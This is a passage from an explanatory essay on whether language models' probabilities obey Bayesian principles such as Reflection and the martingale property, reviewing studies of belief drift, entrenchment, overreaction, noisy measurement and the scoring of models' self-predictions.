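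A coherent system can pass the test under its own probabilities and fail the one based on the log. Recall the agent whose credence of 0.30 in A would rise to 0.632 after a positive test and fall to 0.097 after a negative one. These average 0.30 because the agent gives a positive result a probability of 0.38. Now suppose that the agent is right that the test gives the correct result 80% of the time, but that claims like A are really true half the time. Positive results will then occur half the time too, and the later credences will average

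0.5 × 0.632 + 0.5 × 0.097 = 0.364

The agent's average credence rose six points over the log, although the agent conditionalized correctly every time. It will continue to rise with more tests. Once the evidence has settled every claim, the agent's credences will be near 1 for the true half and near 0 for the false half, so they will average 0.5. The total rise of 20 points equals the initial calibration error.

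An agent that tracked its results would notice 50 positives in every 100 rather than the 38 it expected, and could revise its starting credence. A language model that answers each question in a new conversation can't do this, because it never sees how its earlier forecasts turned out.

A wrong starting belief needn't make the forecasts too high or too low overall. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster predicts a sum of independent random amounts and learns them one at a time. The forecaster knows that each amount averages zero but thinks its standard deviation is 2 when it is really 1. The forecaster's best guess for the sum is right at every stage, so the best guesses show no drift, but the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the claim is that two such amounts will add up to more than 2. The forecaster's credence starts at 24% and averages about 19% after the first amount is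 seen, but the claim is true 8% of the time.

Drift in a log of forecasts doesn't prove that a model violates Reflection. A lack of drift doesn't prove that the model satisfies it either, because a model might state 35%, expect to state 45% next month, and then state 35% again. To test Reflection, researchers who look for drift in language models' past forecasts also have to ask a model how likely it thinks it is to give each possible later forecast.

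### Self-respect

Suppose a developer runs the outside test and tells a system that only 70% of the claims to which it assigned a credence of 0.9 are true. If the system now has a credence of 0.9 in a new claim, should it keep that credence?

A version of Reflection in which the later time is the present seems to say yes:

Cr₀(A | Cr₀(A) = r) = r

Philosophers call this Miller's principle or synchronic Reflection. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, calls it Self-Respect, because it rules out disapproving of one's own present credences. Van Fraassen thought the principle uncontroversial. Violating it seems close to saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", an example of Moore's paradox.

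A short argument also supports the principle. Suppose someone has credence r in A and is certain that she does. Conditioning on her credence being r then adds nothing, so her conditional credence in A is also r. If she is also certain that she has no other credence in A, the principle holds for her wherever it applies.

Christensen's counterexample is about someone without that certainty. Reputable psychologists tell him that people from his culture, including those who sincerely deny it, often have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. He thinks he should take this seriously. But even supposing he has this credence, the probability that he is the Messiah must be below one in a million, since millions of others would have the same credence. Self-Respect would require that probability to be 0.0001.

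Christensen argues that even an ideally rational person shouldn't be completely certain of her own credences. Even if her introspection were flawless, she would need evidence that it was, and no evidence could justify complete certainty. He also rejects a betting argument for the principle, because losing to someone with better information isn't irrational. The bets are partly about what her credence is, and the bookmaker wins because he knows this and she doesn't.

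Still, Christensen thinks Self-Respect is partly right, and he uses an example to show why. Suppose his credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.8. He suspects that he is an optimist, so his credence in sun, conditional on his having that 0.8 credence, is only 0.6. He is also 90% sure that his credence is 0.8. Coherence then requires his credence in sun to be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and at most 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64. His actual credence of 0.8 is above that range, so he is incoherent.

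The better someone knows her own credences, the less she can distrust them without changing them. Christensen sees this as an ordinary consequence of coherence that isn't specific to one's own credences. If his wife's credence in sun were also 0.8, and he were as sure of that and as doubtful of her judgment, the same arithmetic would apply. *Self-Respect Regained* (2011) disputes his rejection of the two arguments and holds that Moore's paradox supports the principle, or at least a slightly weaker one.

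### Roush's recalibration rule

The counterexample depends on uncertainty about one's own credence, but the system with the 70% record may know that its credence is 0.9. Its difficulty comes from what it has learned about its reliability. To deal with this, Roush (2009) separates two readings of Self-Respect in *Second Guessing*. She accepts the restricted reading, on which having a credence of 0.9 isn't by itself a reason to have a different one. She rejects the unrestricted reading, on which the credence should stay at 0.9 whatever one learns about one's reliability. Her example is a witness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident.

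Roush replaces the unrestricted principle with a rule she calls Cal. Write Pr for objective probability, which a track record helps to estimate. Then

Cr(A | Cr(A) = n and Pr(A | Cr(A) = n) = z) = z

Roush's derivation uses David Lewis's Principal Principle (1980), which requires a credence of z in A on the supposition that the objective probability of A is z. Suppose that someone's credence in A is n, and that the objective probability of A when her credence is n is z. Roush argues that the objective probability of A is then z. If the person comes to believe both suppositions, the Principal Principle therefore requires her to change her credence from n to z, a step Roush calls Re-Cal. For example, a system that learns that its 90% claims are true 70% of the time should lower a credence of 0.9 to 0.7. If it learns that its 60% claims are true 75% of the time, it should raise a credence of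 0.6 to 0.75.

Roush thinks someone can coherently hold a credence of 0.9 while being nearly sure that this is her credence and that her 90% claims are true 70% of the time. Roush says this would violate the Principal Principle but not the laws of probability, provided the person has some slight doubt about what her credence is. But by Christensen's arithmetic, if her credence conditional on those two facts is 0.7, as Cal requires, her overall credence can be 0.9 only if she gives the two facts together a probability of at most one third. So a system that follows Cal and knows its own credence has to lower it to 0.7 as soon as it accepts the bad record. It can coherently hold 0.9 beforehand, while it thinks such a record unlikely, though philosophers also dispute how far a coherent system can doubt its own long-run calibration.

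Other rules put less weight on the credence one started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses the rule that confidence in a conclusion should equal one's expected reliability in reaching such conclusions. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under this rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, which seems to give Anton no credit for reasoning well.

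Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz proposed that Ana and Anton should both be 60% confident in whatever the evidence really supports. But Ana can't follow that advice, because she is mistaken about what the evidence supports. Roush's rule starts from the credence a person actually has, so Ana can apply it, but this again means treating her like Anton. That seems acceptable when a developer is correcting a model's forecasts, because the developer usually can't tell which forecasts rest on good reasoning.

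Roush's rule corrects one report at a time, so it doesn't remove drift. In the lost-document example, it leaves both the 0.8 and the later 0.5 unchanged because each is calibrated. Someone with a log of the earlier reports could restore the 0.8, but only by using both reports.

### Correcting the correction

After the system moves from 0.9 to 0.7, if only 60% of its 70% claims are true, it would seem to have to move again, to 0.6, and then check its record for 60% claims. Roush accepts that her rule appears to invite this regress, which resembles the endless second-guessing of people with chronic self-doubt.

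Roush replies that the relevant record is the one for claims corrected from 0.9 to 0.7, not the general record for 70% claims, because the new 0.7 came from such a correction. Each further correction needs a more specific record with fewer cases, and the correcting should stop when the evidence runs out. Roush compares this to ordinary updating, where people revise their credences as new evidence comes in but don't count the same evidence twice. She suspects that in real life the evidence often runs out after the first correction.

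The reply works well in the simplest case. Suppose the system has made 100 claims at 90%, of which 70 were true, and the developer corrects them all to 70%. The same 100 claims are now at 70%, and 70% of them are true, so no second correction is due. A further change would need a reason to single out some of the claims. Perhaps 20 were about the British economy, and only 12 of those were true. That is 60%, but if the real rate were 70%, a result of 12 or fewer would still happen about 23% of the time. Roush's rule doesn't specify whether to use the larger record or the more relevant one, and with so few cases that choice can affect the corrected credence more than the rule does.

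Correcting a language model's overconfidence can also change how it forecasts. If the developer puts the 70% figure in the prompt, the model may state lower probabilities. The old record came from forecasts made without that figure, so the developer needs a new record for forecasts made with it. Applying the old correction to the new numbers could correct the same overconfidence twice. The developer can avoid this by leaving the prompt alone and adjusting the model's numbers afterward. Foster and Stine point out that this kind of repair requires no change to the forecasting model.

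## Do models' probabilities drift predictably?

A model that satisfies the expected-posterior constraint expects its credence in a claim to stay the same on average. If an outsider could still have predicted which way its credences would move, the model may be updating badly. Researchers have looked for such drift as models reread their own answers, reason, and receive new evidence. Most of these tests average over questions researchers chose, so they measure drift against a record rather than against the model's own expectations.

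### Answering the same question many times

Suppose a model writes down an answer drawn at random from its own probabilities, then computes new probabilities for the next answer. The drawn answer gives it no new information about the world. The probabilities may still change after each draw, but under the martingale property the changes must average to zero.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property on artificial data, such as coin flips and normally distributed numbers. They found violations and concluded that language models are not, in general, Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *From Drift to Coherence*. They thought the artificial tasks were too far from ordinary use, so they used multiple-choice questions instead.

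The researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to settle on a probability for each option and then write 100 answers to the same question, one letter per line, each drawn from those probabilities. After each letter, they recorded the token probabilities for the next one. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. The probabilities from OLMo-3-7B, another small open model, also drifted early.

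A stable average doesn't prove that the later probabilities form a martingale, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The probability of one option could predictably rise in half the runs and fall in the other half, leaving the average unchanged.

Two remedies each reduced drift in both models on all three question sets, and combining them worked best. One, called answer seeding, puts a few answers from ordinary, separate calls into the prompt before the list begins. The other, fine-tuning, further trains the model so that its prediction for an earlier answer matches its average prediction for a later one, up to six places ahead. A theorem in the paper shows that little drift can remain if these two predictions are nearly identical for every pair of positions.

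Whether the stabilized probabilities are better is another matter. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results on two of the question sets were:

| How the probabilities were obtained | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA calibration error | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single answer | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| Long list, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
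| Long list, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

Without seeds, the list settled on probabilities much less accurate than the model's ordinary answer. This is evidence against Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the settled probabilities are the model's "true" belief, which the model fails to reach at the start. Fine-tuning preserved accuracy and gave better calibration than the ordinary answer on both sets. But less drift did not always mean better calibration. With OLMo-3-7B on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, the unseeded list had the lowest calibration error, 0.094, compared with 0.299 for the fine-tuned model with five seeds.

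The model is instructed in the prompt to ignore its previous answers, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would have the same probabilities on every line. Some of the drift is therefore a failure to sample on request, which Jang and colleagues had found in other models. The list contains no evidence, so the drift isn't a failure to learn from it.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

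Written reasoning can contain real arguments, so a change in credence along the way may be justified. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked whether models instead tend to argue themselves further into the view they started with, which they call belief entrenchment. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of earlier and later credences:

later credence − earlier credence = β₁ × earlier credence + β₀ + error

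The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. It is zero if the martingale property holds, positive if high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, and negative if credences tend to return toward the middle.

The study used six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They worked on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed value questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference should accept submitted papers. Each model ran under three conditions: no special instructions, an instruction to think critically, and an instruction to argue only for its existing view.

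Step-by-step reasoning had 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 settings. The score was positive in 51 of them and significantly above zero in 48. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

He and colleagues report average scores for step-by-step reasoning of 0.037 on forecasting, 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 on paper review. The paper review average appears to ignore minus signs, since the 18 individual scores average 0.057 with the signs kept.

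These scores are per step of reasoning. A score of 0.037 means that a credence of 0.9 rises by about 1.5 points more in one step than a credence of 0.5. If the same slope applied at each of ten steps, the 40-point gap between them would grow to about 58 points, so a small score can matter in a long chain of reasoning.

All three negative scores come from paper review under the instruction to argue only for the existing view, which should have produced the most entrenchment. In forecasting, the instructions worked as intended, with scores averaging 0.062 under the instruction to argue only for the existing view, 0.031 under no instruction and 0.018 under the instruction to think critically.

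He and colleagues also found that settings with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. In forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. The relationship remained when they allowed for differences between models, prompts, domains and reasoning techniques. They did not establish it for paper review, where they suspect acceptance decisions are too erratic to serve as a standard. They describe the effect on forecasting as causal, but a comparison across settings can't show that. Training a model to reduce its Martingale Score and then checking its forecasts, which they propose as future work, would be a better test.

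A larger difficulty is that the models under study didn't state these credences themselves. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, read each chain of reasoning as an independent observer and gave its own probability after every step. Its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other judge models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems. The ratings are therefore fairly reproducible, but they measure how much the reasoning would change a reader's credence. A model whose own stated probability never changed could still get a positive score if its text became steadily more persuasive.

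The judge also received the whole chain of reasoning at once. It was told to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones, but seeing the conclusion may have affected its early ratings, which would push the slope up. Suppose the true credences form a martingale, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, and the updates have a standard deviation of 0.15. If each early rating includes a fifth of the coming update, the measured slope will be about 0.06, which is more than the average in forecasting. The agreement between judges doesn't rule this out, because they all received the reasoning in the same format, but showing the judge one step at a time would.

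### How measurement noise creates drift

Random errors in the measured credences lower the slope. If the first measurement is too high by chance, the second will usually be lower, and vice versa. The measured credences then seem to drift toward the middle even if the true ones don't.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) work out the size of this effect in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. Let s be the standard deviation of the true credences across questions, and σ the standard deviation of the measurement errors. If the true credences form a martingale and the errors are independent, then with enough data the measured slope is

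−σ² / (s² + σ²)

For example, errors of 0.10 and a true spread of 0.25 give −0.01 / 0.0725, or about −0.14. A perfectly coherent model's credences would appear to move about 14% of the way toward the average credence at every update.

This bias can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and correcting for it would make them larger. With the same spread and independent errors of only 0.05, a measured slope of 0.037 corresponds to a true slope of about 0.08. The correction would be smaller if the judge made similar errors at neighboring steps, because similar errors cancel when one credence is subtracted from the next. Such errors seem likely for a judge that rates a whole chain in one pass.

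To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues use three successive measurements instead of two. Write b₀, b₁ and b₂ for them. The corrected slope is

Cov(b₂ − b₁, b₀) / Cov(b₁, b₀)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The error in b₁ no longer appears on both sides of the comparison in the numerator, and the error in b₀ is unrelated to the errors in b₁ and b₂. They tried this on a simulated agent that updates exactly by Bayes' theorem, adding noise to its credences. The ordinary slope came out at −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts. The corrected slope was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

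### Movement and uncertainty

Their second test uses an identity named after the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. It compares how much a credence moves with how much uncertainty it removes. For a yes-or-no claim, the movement at each step is the squared change in the credence b, and the uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is 0.5 and zero when b is 0 or 1. If the credences form a martingale from b₀ to b_T, then

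E[Σ (b_t − b_{t−1})²] = E[b₀(1 − b₀) − b_T(1 − b_T)]

The expected total movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Foster and Stine's rule covers the special case where forecasts end at 0 or 1, so no uncertainty remains.

In the growth example, the model's credence of 35% will go to 65% with probability 0.4 and to 15% with probability 0.6. The expected movement is 0.4 × 0.30² + 0.6 × 0.20² = 0.06. The uncertainty starts at 0.2275 and then averages 0.4 × 0.2275 + 0.6 × 0.1275 = 0.1675, so it falls on average by 0.06, the same as the expected movement.

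For one step, the expected squared change is E[b₁²] − 2b₀E[b₁] + b₀², which equals E[b₁²] − b₀² because E[b₁] = b₀. The expected fall in uncertainty is b₀ − b₀² − E[b₁] + E[b₁²], which also equals E[b₁²] − b₀². Adding up the steps gives the full identity.

A credence that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in three equal steps has a movement of only 0.03 but reduces uncertainty by 0.09. One that rises to 0.8 and then returns to 0.5, as in the lost-document example, leaves uncertainty unchanged. Either path can occur by chance in a coherent agent. But if movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty on average, the agent seems to be overreacting to evidence. If movement is smaller than the reduction on average, the agent seems to be moving too slowly toward its final credence.

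Noise distorts this test too. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 add 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 to the expected movement at each step. They don't change the expected fall in uncertainty, because they lower the measured uncertainty equally at the start and the end. Akke and colleagues estimate the added movement and subtract it.

The slope and the movement test are closely related. For any single step, whether or not the credences form a martingale, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (b₁ − b₀)(1 − 2b₀). If the credences do not change on average, the mean of this quantity is −2 times the slope times the variance of the earlier credences. In that case, a negative slope implies excess movement, so when both tests indicate overreaction, the second adds little independent evidence.

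### Overreaction in choosing experiments

Akke and colleagues applied these tests to five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each campaign, a model chose batches of experiments over ten rounds. In one task, it looked for the best combination of conditions for a chemical reaction, choosing from 12 ligands, four bases, four solvents, three concentrations and three temperatures. After each round, the researchers gave it the results from a table of existing data. Unlike the models in the Martingale Score study, these models received new evidence between credences.

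GPT-5-mini read the reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each option being in the best combination. This produced 673,702 credences from 13,484 pieces of reasoning across six datasets. At every step, the slope was negative and the movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty, even after the corrections for noise. Both results held whether the prompt gave real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and birds. Credences moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones.

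So these models appear to overreact to evidence, whereas the earlier ones appeared to entrench their views. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench their views when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive it. That would fit both results, but the studies also differ in their models, judges and questions. A single experiment that tested the same models with the same judge, both with and without new data, would separate these explanations.

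Exaggerated credences could also look like overreaction. The extracted credences were overconfident, with calibration errors of about 0.29 against a rough standard for which options were good, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. Suppose a coherent credence of 0.8 will next move to 0.94 with probability 0.68 or to 0.5 with probability 0.32. If the judge records 0.8 as 0.9 and 0.94 as 0.98 but records 0.5 correctly, the recorded credence falls from 0.90 to an average of 0.83. The noise correction can't remove this apparent drift, because the judge makes the same error every time.

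To check the judge, the researchers also derived credences from how often each option appeared in the batches that a model proposed. The two measures correlated at 0.76 and both showed overreaction, so the judge is less likely to have produced the whole effect. But choices can also exaggerate credences, since a model that thinks one option is slightly better than the rest may include it in every experiment.

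The models' choices suggest why they might overreact. They stayed close to the combinations already listed in the prompt, although they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning. When the researchers removed the list of past results, so that the model could access them only through a statistical tool, it explored more. This shows that the list influences what the models try next, but it doesn't directly show that the list causes their credences to drift.

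### Why a slope is weak evidence either way

A slope of zero doesn't prove that credences form a martingale. If reasoning raised every credence by ten points, the updates would be predictable, but the Martingale Score would be zero because the whole increase would appear in the intercept, β₀. Jhang found drift of this kind in two models, whose credences shifted by about two points on average after reasoning.

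Drift can also occur when both the slope and the average change are zero. Suppose a third of credences start at 0.2 and rise by five points, a third start at 0.5 and fall by ten, and a third start at 0.8 and rise by five. The slope and the average change are both zero, and movement equals the fall in uncertainty, yet anyone who knew the pattern could predict every update. Sorting the updates by starting credence, as Foo and Chang do, would reveal this pattern but would miss drift that depends on something else, such as the question's topic or wording.

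A nonzero slope, on the other hand, doesn't prove that the model updates irrationally, because miscalibrated initial credences can drift even if every update is correct. If a model starts out underconfident, for example, evidence will tend to push its high credences up and its low ones down. This makes the slope positive, which He and colleagues would call entrenchment.

A slope can also appear because the later prompt leaves out earlier context or because the choice of news was biased, and drift may be reasonable for a system that is uncertain about its own credences. A slope is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. Researchers can measure the noise by repeating each question, check whether the starting credences were calibrated, and see whether the drift remains when the later prompt contains everything in the earlier one.

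### Do priors and posteriors fit together?

Another approach is to compare a model's probabilities for a single question with one another, which requires no average over questions. In the simplest version, the expected-evidence check, the model gives the probability of a claim, the probability that some evidence will appear, and the claim's probability if the evidence appears and if it doesn't. The last two, weighted by how likely each case is, should average to the first, as they did in the growth example. But the model gives all four numbers before it sees the evidence. The model in that example passed the check, yet it stated 50% instead of 65% after the strong figure. Detecting such a failure requires showing the model the evidence.

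Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this with the probabilities of phrases in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one example, a text about literature continues "My favourite author is", followed by either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The prior is the probability of each name. The researchers then insert a sentence saying that the speaker prefers reading social observers and measure the names' probabilities again. Separately, they put the author first and measure the probability of that sentence. If the sentence is four times as likely after Austen as after Shakespeare, then by Bayes' theorem, inserting it should multiply the odds of Austen against Shakespeare by four.

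Imran and colleagues compared the required and actual changes in 6,460 cases, on a logarithmic scale, and called the correlation between them the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. The coefficient ranged from 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.743 for the Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. Imran and colleagues connect this trend with a finding by Paleka and colleagues (2025) that larger models break rules of logic and probability less often.

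All the models moved their credences too little. The slope of actual against required changes was at most 0.48 among the published results, where 1 would be correct. At that slope, evidence that should raise a credence from 50% to 80% raises it only to about 66%. A high correlation doesn't rule out this error, because a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. The change was in the required direction in 64% to 76% of cases.

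Noise may explain part of this shortfall. The required change comes from the probability of a whole phrase, which depends on wording as well as meaning. If wording adds as much variation to the required changes as meaning does, a perfectly coherent model will have a slope of 0.5 rather than 1. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes where the evidence phrases were less likely, which suggests that the phrases affect the slope. The method also may not measure credences, since the probability that some speaker will name Jane Austen isn't obviously a credence in any claim.

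Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical kind of updating in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They took patient records from a diabetes dataset and randomly split each patient's measurements into two parts. The model saw the first part and was asked whether the patient had diabetes. It answered with a single letter, T or F, and the token probability of that letter served as the prior. It then saw the rest and answered again, which gave the posterior. The researchers also asked the model how likely the second set of measurements would be if the patient did or did not have diabetes. From these likelihoods and the prior, they calculated the posterior that Bayes' theorem requires.

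The seven models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. The mean squared gap between the calculated and actual posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, which did best, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A squared gap of 0.06 corresponds to a difference of about 24 percentage points. Such a gap could come from errors in the update itself or from bad estimates of the likelihoods, which are hard to judge. For example, few doctors could say how probable a particular combination of age, weight and blood pressure is among diabetics.

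The accuracy of the predictions is clearer evidence of a problem. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, even though the model had more information. It also predicted the diagnosis worse than the posterior calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods. For those models, a user would have done better to ask for the prior and likelihoods and apply Bayes' theorem than to ask for the answer directly.

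Pal and colleagues also asked the models to bet on Metaculus questions and compared the bets with the models' measured credences. The bets matched the side that the model's credence favored at most 79% of the time, across all models and set-ups. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so ignorance of betting doesn't explain the mismatches well. The market price in the betting prompt may have changed the models' credences, despite an instruction to bet in line with their own. The measured probabilities may also have limited influence on what the models do.

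More recent models update much better when they can reason first. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, from October 2026, tests this partly with an invented science called ProteinWorld. The researchers make up classes of protein, including their names and attributes, and specify how likely each experiment is to give each result for each class. They also give the model a prior, so they can calculate the correct posterior after every experiment. In an easy version, a formula gives this posterior, while in a hard version the researchers have to approximate it by simulation.

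The researchers measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each class's correct probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the correct probability and the model's, then adds up the results. It penalizes a model heavily for ruling out a class too early. If the correct probability of a class is 0.10 and the model gives it 0.000001, the lowest value the researchers allow, that class alone adds about 1.15 to the divergence. If the model gives it 0.05, it adds about 0.07.

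Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, recent models calculated the exact posterior when a formula existed and remained consistent over ten or more data points. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no formula. This fits the diabetes result, where applying Bayes' theorem to a model's own numbers usually improved on its direct answer. But ProteinWorld supplies the prior and the rules that determine the likelihoods, whereas a model answering a question about British economic growth has to estimate both, and errors in those estimates can make its posterior wrong even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

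## How self-predictions are elicited and scored

The drift studies compared a model's earlier credences with its later ones but did not have the model predict the later ones. To test self-prediction, a researcher chooses a behavior for the model to predict, gets the prediction in one conversation, observes the behavior in others, and scores how well the two match.

### What to ask the model to predict

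The simplest thing to ask a model to predict is its own answer. A researcher asks, "What would you say if someone asked you for the capital of Australia?" and separately asks for the capital of Australia. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Looking Inward* that the model can ignore the hypothetical and just answer the question. Its prediction will then match its answer, but this shows only that the same network gives the same answer to nearly the same prompt.

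Binder and colleagues therefore ask the model to predict a property of its answer. In one example, the model has to predict the second character of its response if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would say "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". Other questions ask whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model may still work out its answer internally and then read off the property, which Binder and colleagues consider a plausible way for introspection to work. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that could tell it would say "Togo" might still get the second letter wrong.

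Another common target is the probability that the model's answer is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before answering, which concerns the model's chance of solving the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which concerns one particular answer. Suppose a model answers "1912" 70% of the time, with 80% confidence, and "1921" the rest of the time, with 20% confidence. Its confidence before answering should be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%. It will never state 62% after answering, but this is not an error.

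A model can predict its own correctness well just by recognizing hard questions, which takes knowledge of the world as well as of itself. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence matches whether a model later stands by its answer much better than whether the answer is right, so it can predict behavior well even when it predicts accuracy poorly.

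A test of reflection compares the model's forecast with its own later credence. In the growth example, the model forecast that it would state 65% after a strong output figure, but it stated 50%. An accurate forecast would have shown that the model can anticipate its response to evidence, but not that the response is good.

### Separate contexts and repeated samples

The researcher asks for the prediction in one run of the model and obtains the behavior in other runs that don't contain the prediction, so the model can't copy it. The behavior prompt should match the one described in the prediction prompt word for word, and the temperature should stay fixed, because changes in wording or temperature can change a model's answers.

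Binder and colleagues don't let the model reason in writing before it predicts, because it could write out its answer and then read the property it was asked to predict off the text. The behavior being predicted can still include reasoning. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models ethical dilemmas with two options. A model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, and the researchers averaged its final probabilities for the options. In other runs, they asked it to predict, without reasoning, which option it would eventually choose. They also asked it to choose immediately, because a model might report its first inclination as its prediction. The prediction is informative only if it is closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choice is.

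A single run shows one answer but not how likely the model was to give it, so estimating that probability by counting answers at temperature 1 takes many runs. If the true rate of A is 70%, the estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and the estimate from a hundred runs has one of about 5. In their main test, Binder and colleagues avoid repeated runs by setting the temperature to 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. One run is then enough to find the model's answer, but it doesn't distinguish a model that slightly favors A from one that is almost certain to say A.

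### Scoring a predicted frequency

Suppose a model answers A in 70% of samples but predicts that it will do so in 90%. As with the forecaster who held 0.7 and reported 0.9, its expected Brier score is 0.25, whereas predicting 70% would give 0.21. The excess of 0.04 is the squared error of the self-prediction, (0.9 − 0.7)². The other 0.21 comes from the randomness of the answers, and better self-knowledge would not reduce it.

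Raw Brier scores can rank models' self-predictions in the wrong order. A model that answers A half the time and predicts exactly 50% scores 0.25. A model that always answers A but predicts 80% gets a better score, 0.04, even though its prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

Nobody can calculate the excess for a single forecast of British growth, because the quarter happens only once. With a model's answers, a researcher can sample again and estimate it. The obvious estimate, the squared gap between the prediction and the observed share of A, is too high on average because the observed share is itself off by chance. With ten samples in the example above, it averages 0.061 instead of 0.04. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a correction. If f is the prediction and p̂ is the share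 of A in n samples, the corrected estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

This is right on average when n is at least two. A single estimate can be negative, so the researcher should average over many questions.

A success rate can also serve as the target. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), a model with some evidence in its prompt must choose between answering now and looking for more. Its confidence is the probability of the token for answering now, divided by the combined probability of the tokens for the two options. During training, the researchers compare this confidence with the share of correct answers among several samples. The expected loss is lowest exactly when the confidence equals the true success rate.

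### Why squared error elicits only an average

If a model forecasts its later credence as q, and the credence turns out to be C, the expected squared error is

E[(q − C)²] = (q − E[C])² + Var(C)

The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when q is the mean of C. In the growth example, the later credence will be 65% with probability 0.4 and 15% with probability 0.6. The best forecast is therefore 35%, even though the model is certain not to state 35% later. A model that expected no news and was certain to repeat 35% would give the same forecast.

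This leaves out the spread, which can matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to wait for news. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses coins to separate what a model believes from how much evidence is behind it. The prompts give a record of a coin's flips, add 8, 16 or 32 new ones and ask for the next outcome. The amount of evidence in the record affects how far the new flips should move a credence. For example, a statistician might start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, then see two heads in four flips of one coin and 50 heads in 100 flips of another. Her credence in heads on the next flip is 50% for both coins, and so is the credence she expects to have after 16 more flips. But if 12 of those 16 are heads, her credence will rise to 68% for the coin with the short record and only 53% for the coin with the long one. Before the new flips, the standard deviation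 of her later credence is about 16 percentage points for the short record and 2 for the long one.

To elicit the spread, a researcher can ask for the probability of each possible later credence and use a score for whole distributions. One that Boeken and colleagues describe is the energy score. Let Y and Y′ be two independent draws from the predicted distribution, and y the credence the model later states. The score is

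E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

and lower is better. The first part is the average distance between the prediction and what happened. Used alone, it would reward a forecaster for naming a single value even when it was unsure, and the second part cancels that advantage.

In the growth example, a model that predicts 65% with probability 0.4 and 15% with probability 0.6 scores 0.18 if it later states 65% and 0.08 if it states 15%. If those probabilities are right, its expected score is 0.12. A model that predicts 35% with certainty scores 0.30 and 0.20 in the same two cases, for an expected score of 0.24. Squared error on the mean gives both predictions the same score because both have a mean of 35%.

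This works because the researcher observes the later credence itself. A single "Yes" or "No" wouldn't be enough. If the model answers "Yes" with probability equal to its later credence, the overall chance of "Yes" is 60% both when that credence is certain to be 60% and when it is equally likely to be 20% or 100%.

### A direct test of the expected-posterior constraint

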